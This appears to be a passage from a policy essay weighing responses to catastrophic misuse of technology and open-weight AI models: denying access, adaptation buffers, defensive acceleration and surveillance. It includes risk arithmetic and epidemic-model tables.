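A ban would therefore need both countries. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by American and Chinese specialists, explores whether the two governments could coordinate against the misuse of AI by non-state groups. They have a common interest because a pathogen released by terrorists would spread across borders, but each country also gains when people abroad build on its models.

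Defenders of open release often say that critics blame a model for help that people could get elsewhere. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with search engines and existing technology. This is a sensible test of a single release, but it can miss the cumulative effect of many. If each new model adds 10% to what attackers could do with the previous one, each increase looks small, but ten releases together add about 160%.

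There are options between a ban and unrestricted release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer attacks, and judged that even this version stayed below the High level in its safety framework. In the same month, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported that they had filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, but could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Such filtering probably hinders beginners more than experts, who know what to supply.

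Supporters of denying access can also reply that even a temporary restriction can be worthwhile. Toner finds that many of them, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, and she agrees with them about that.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's alternative is to treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In computer security, governments could help power and water companies rework their defences, and developers could build the best models into widely used security software. In biology, governments could fund vaccines that work against many strains, monitor diseases more closely and stockpile protective equipment. Toner stresses that she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

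Bernardi and colleagues propose a broader framework, which covers ways to avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an attack on a power grid, these might be, respectively, prosecuting people who sell attack tools, isolating the control systems and keeping spare transformers. Some of these measures need no advanced technology, so they do not depend on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

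The buffer is the diffusion lag plus any warning defenders get before the first model with the capability exists. Toner wants to lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying their wide release. In the earlier example, defenders had four months and needed 16. A forecast six months before the first model and a further six-month delay in release would give them the other 12 months.

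Toner's example suggests how easily people can waste a buffer. In 2025 she wrote that the buffer for AI models able to help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because companies' tests gave clear warning. If open-weight models trailed by only the few months that Epoch AI has measured, people could download models as good as those of early 2025 by the end of that year. Clean air and broad vaccines had not reached most people by then. One measure on her list, the DNA-screening rules in President Biden's order on AI, was already in doubt when she wrote, because President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models suggests that the wasted time has not mattered much so far, but this is due to the difficulty of biology rather than any preparation.

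Computer security has done better, because Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders early access to their strongest models. But a hospital that can't repair its old systems gains little from learning about their flaws early.

A more basic problem is that there may be no buffer. Somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, or several new threats could arrive at once. Toner acknowledges both possibilities and writes that if AI advances that fast, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still thinks effort is better spent on preparing than on restricting access. Her view is convincing where access will become cheap whatever governments do, but less so where a bottleneck could last for decades, as it has with uranium.

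### Building protection first

People can prepare before they have a specific warning. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people. He includes open-source vaccines and healthier indoor air among the areas of progress.

The idea resembles an older principle of Bostrom's, differential technological development. Bostrom wants to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or at least soon afterwards. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not be worth the easier route to a bomb. Buterin adds the condition that technologies should distribute power rather than let a small elite decide what is right for everybody. He prefers the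 defences of democratic Switzerland to the castles of medieval lords.

Clean air shows how much a general defence could achieve. In the earlier epidemic model, each early case infects R other people. The table gives the model's results when air cleaning prevents some of this transmission.

| Share of transmission prevented | Share infected if R starts at 2 | Share infected if R starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|
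| None | 80% | 94% |
| 30% | 51% | 82% |
| 40% | 31% | 73% |
| 55% | No large epidemic | 47% |

The benefit depends on how contagious the disease is and on how many buildings have the equipment. If equipment that halves transmission is installed in only half of the places where people infect each other, it prevents about a quarter of all transmission. But using it doesn't require knowing which airborne disease is coming or monitoring anyone.

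Vaccines are more specific and slower. In 2020, the first American authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine came about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut this to 100 days. But if an outbreak starts with ten infections and new infections double every five days, there will be about 10 million new infections by day 100. Masks and clean air would have to slow the disease until the vaccine was ready. At an assumed price of $30 each, reusable masks for everybody on Earth would cost $240 billion, roughly a fifth of the panopticon's cost for one year. Somebody would still have to distribute the masks and persuade people to wear them.

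For software, Buterin, quoted by the news site Bitcoinist, recommends formal verification, sandboxing and secure hardware. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Sandboxing confines a program so that a flaw in it can't damage the rest of the computer. In 2009 researchers in Australia announced a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. Hardly anybody would put that much effort into verifying ordinary software, but AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce the work. A proof can't make up for an important omission in the specification or stop an employee from giving away a password.

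Private buyers are unlikely to pay for enough protection, because an air cleaner also protects people who didn't pay for it. Bitcoinist reports that Buterin wants decentralised public funding, including "quadratic funding", in which a common pool tops up donations to favour projects with broad support. The formula adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the total, so a project receives $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but $100 if one person gives $100. Somebody still has to fill the pool and stop donors from inventing extra identities.

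The main weakness of defensive acceleration is timing. Buterin supports his optimism with examples of problems that later technology helped to solve, including smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. People had years to notice and respond to those problems, but a fast pandemic would allow much less time, and an attacker may be able to choose a disease that avoids the existing defences. The best reply is that air cleaning and secure software need to be in place before an attack, which is a reason to start now. That reply does not apply to weapons with no known affordable defence, such as nuclear bombs. Buterin is wary of military technology, since a weapon built to defend one country can soon help to attack another.

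### The danger of power in few hands

When a dangerous capability is restricted, somebody usually still has it. Orwell feared costly weapons because only a few states could have them, and the history of killing by states gives his fear some support. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments killed about 170 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987. Other scholars think this estimate is much too high, but even a third of it would be far more people than terrorists have ever killed.

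Some defenders of political liberty and technological progress argue that global surveillance would be harmful even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. They say surveillance is unnecessary because cheap vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could also defeat an engineered disease. They also say it is insufficient, because a government that can prevent a catastrophe may not choose to. Most states subsidise farming at great expense because a small group benefits and everybody else hardly notices the cost, and a world government would face the same pressures on a larger scale.

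They add that surveillance could make things worse. To stay in power, a world government would need stronger weapons and better AI than anyone else, so it would have a reason to look for dangerous technologies itself. It would also have a reason to suppress inventions that might weaken its control, including some that could protect people.

The claim that surveillance is unnecessary is partly a matter of definition. If a vaccine would be enough under existing conditions, the disease is not a black ball in Bostrom's sense. The two sides' main disagreement is over whether every dangerous technology has an affordable antidote, and nobody knows whether that is true. A stronger objection is that governments might not use their power well. Bostrom describes what a well-run system could do, but gives little reason to expect that it would be well run.

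The same critics would prefer faster progress, so that defences arrive sooner. If a defence normally comes four years after a weapon, doubling the speed of invention cuts the wait to two. But if installing the defence takes another five years either way, the dangerous period falls only from nine years to seven, and an attacker may need to use the weapon only once in that time.

Advocates of open AI models worry about powerful companies as well as governments. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought that wide deployment would let larger actors check smaller bad ones. That is closer to Clancy's argument about defenders than to the Colt principle. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

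Open models provide some protection against concentrated power. Independent researchers can examine them, and no company or ministry can cut off a newspaper that runs one on its own computers. But a state can run far more copies than a citizen can, so access to the parameters doesn't make them equals.

The argument for wide access resembles the argument for gun ownership that armed citizens deter criminals and tyrants. In Carlyle's story, the professor's pistol works because the smuggler can see it and wants to live, and because each man can shoot only one person at a time. None of these conditions holds for a contagious pathogen. Owning one would not protect anyone from someone else's, and releasing it in retaliation would only kill more people. If everyone on Earth had such a weapon and fear of retaliation restrained all but one person in a million, 8,000 people would still be willing to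 use it.

This is a decisive reply to anyone who wants to equalise access to weapons that can harm everybody, but it is less decisive for AI models, which have many other uses. In computer security, a defender with the same model as the attacker can find the same flaws and repair them, so sharing the model can protect people directly. In biology, downloading a model does not give a hospital a vaccine. The case for openness is therefore strong for most models and for defensive security tools, but weak for models that could help somebody design a pathogen.

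### Which part of the risk each response changes

Expected harm per year is roughly the number of capable actors, times the chance that each one attacks, times the harm per attack. The four responses change different factors in this calculation.

| Response | Number of capable actors | Chance that each carries out an attack | Harm done by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and policing | Little change | Falls a great deal if the system is nearly perfect | Little change |
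| Denying access | Falls, often only for a time | Little change | Little change |
| Adaptation buffer | Rises later | Little change | Falls if defenders use the time |
| Defensive acceleration | Falls if defences make a catastrophe harder to cause | May fall if attacks look pointless | Falls |

Suppose there are 1,000 capable actors, each has a one in a million chance of attacking per year, and an attack kills 100 million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. Cutting the number of actors, the chance of an attack or the deaths per attack by 90% reduces the toll to 10,000, but the gain is temporary if the number of actors keeps doubling.

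Reducing the number of actors and reducing the harm per attack lead to the same average harm, but they differ in their worst cases. With fewer actors, a single attack still kills 100 million people. If the harm is reduced instead, an attack kills 10 million, so it would take ten attacks to kill as many. Reducing the harm is therefore better if the aim is to prevent a global catastrophe rather than to lower the average, unless many attacks happen close together.

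Spreading defences has an advantage only where the defences work. For nuclear weapons, denying access has been the better strategy, because no country can reliably protect its cities from a large attack, and the difficulty of getting fissile material has kept small groups from building weapons for 80 years. Computer attacks are nearly the opposite case. Attack software is hard to restrict because copies cost almost nothing, but defenders can repair the flaws it exploits. Biology lies in between, because some materials and information are still scarce enough to control, and clean air or masks would still work if those controls failed.
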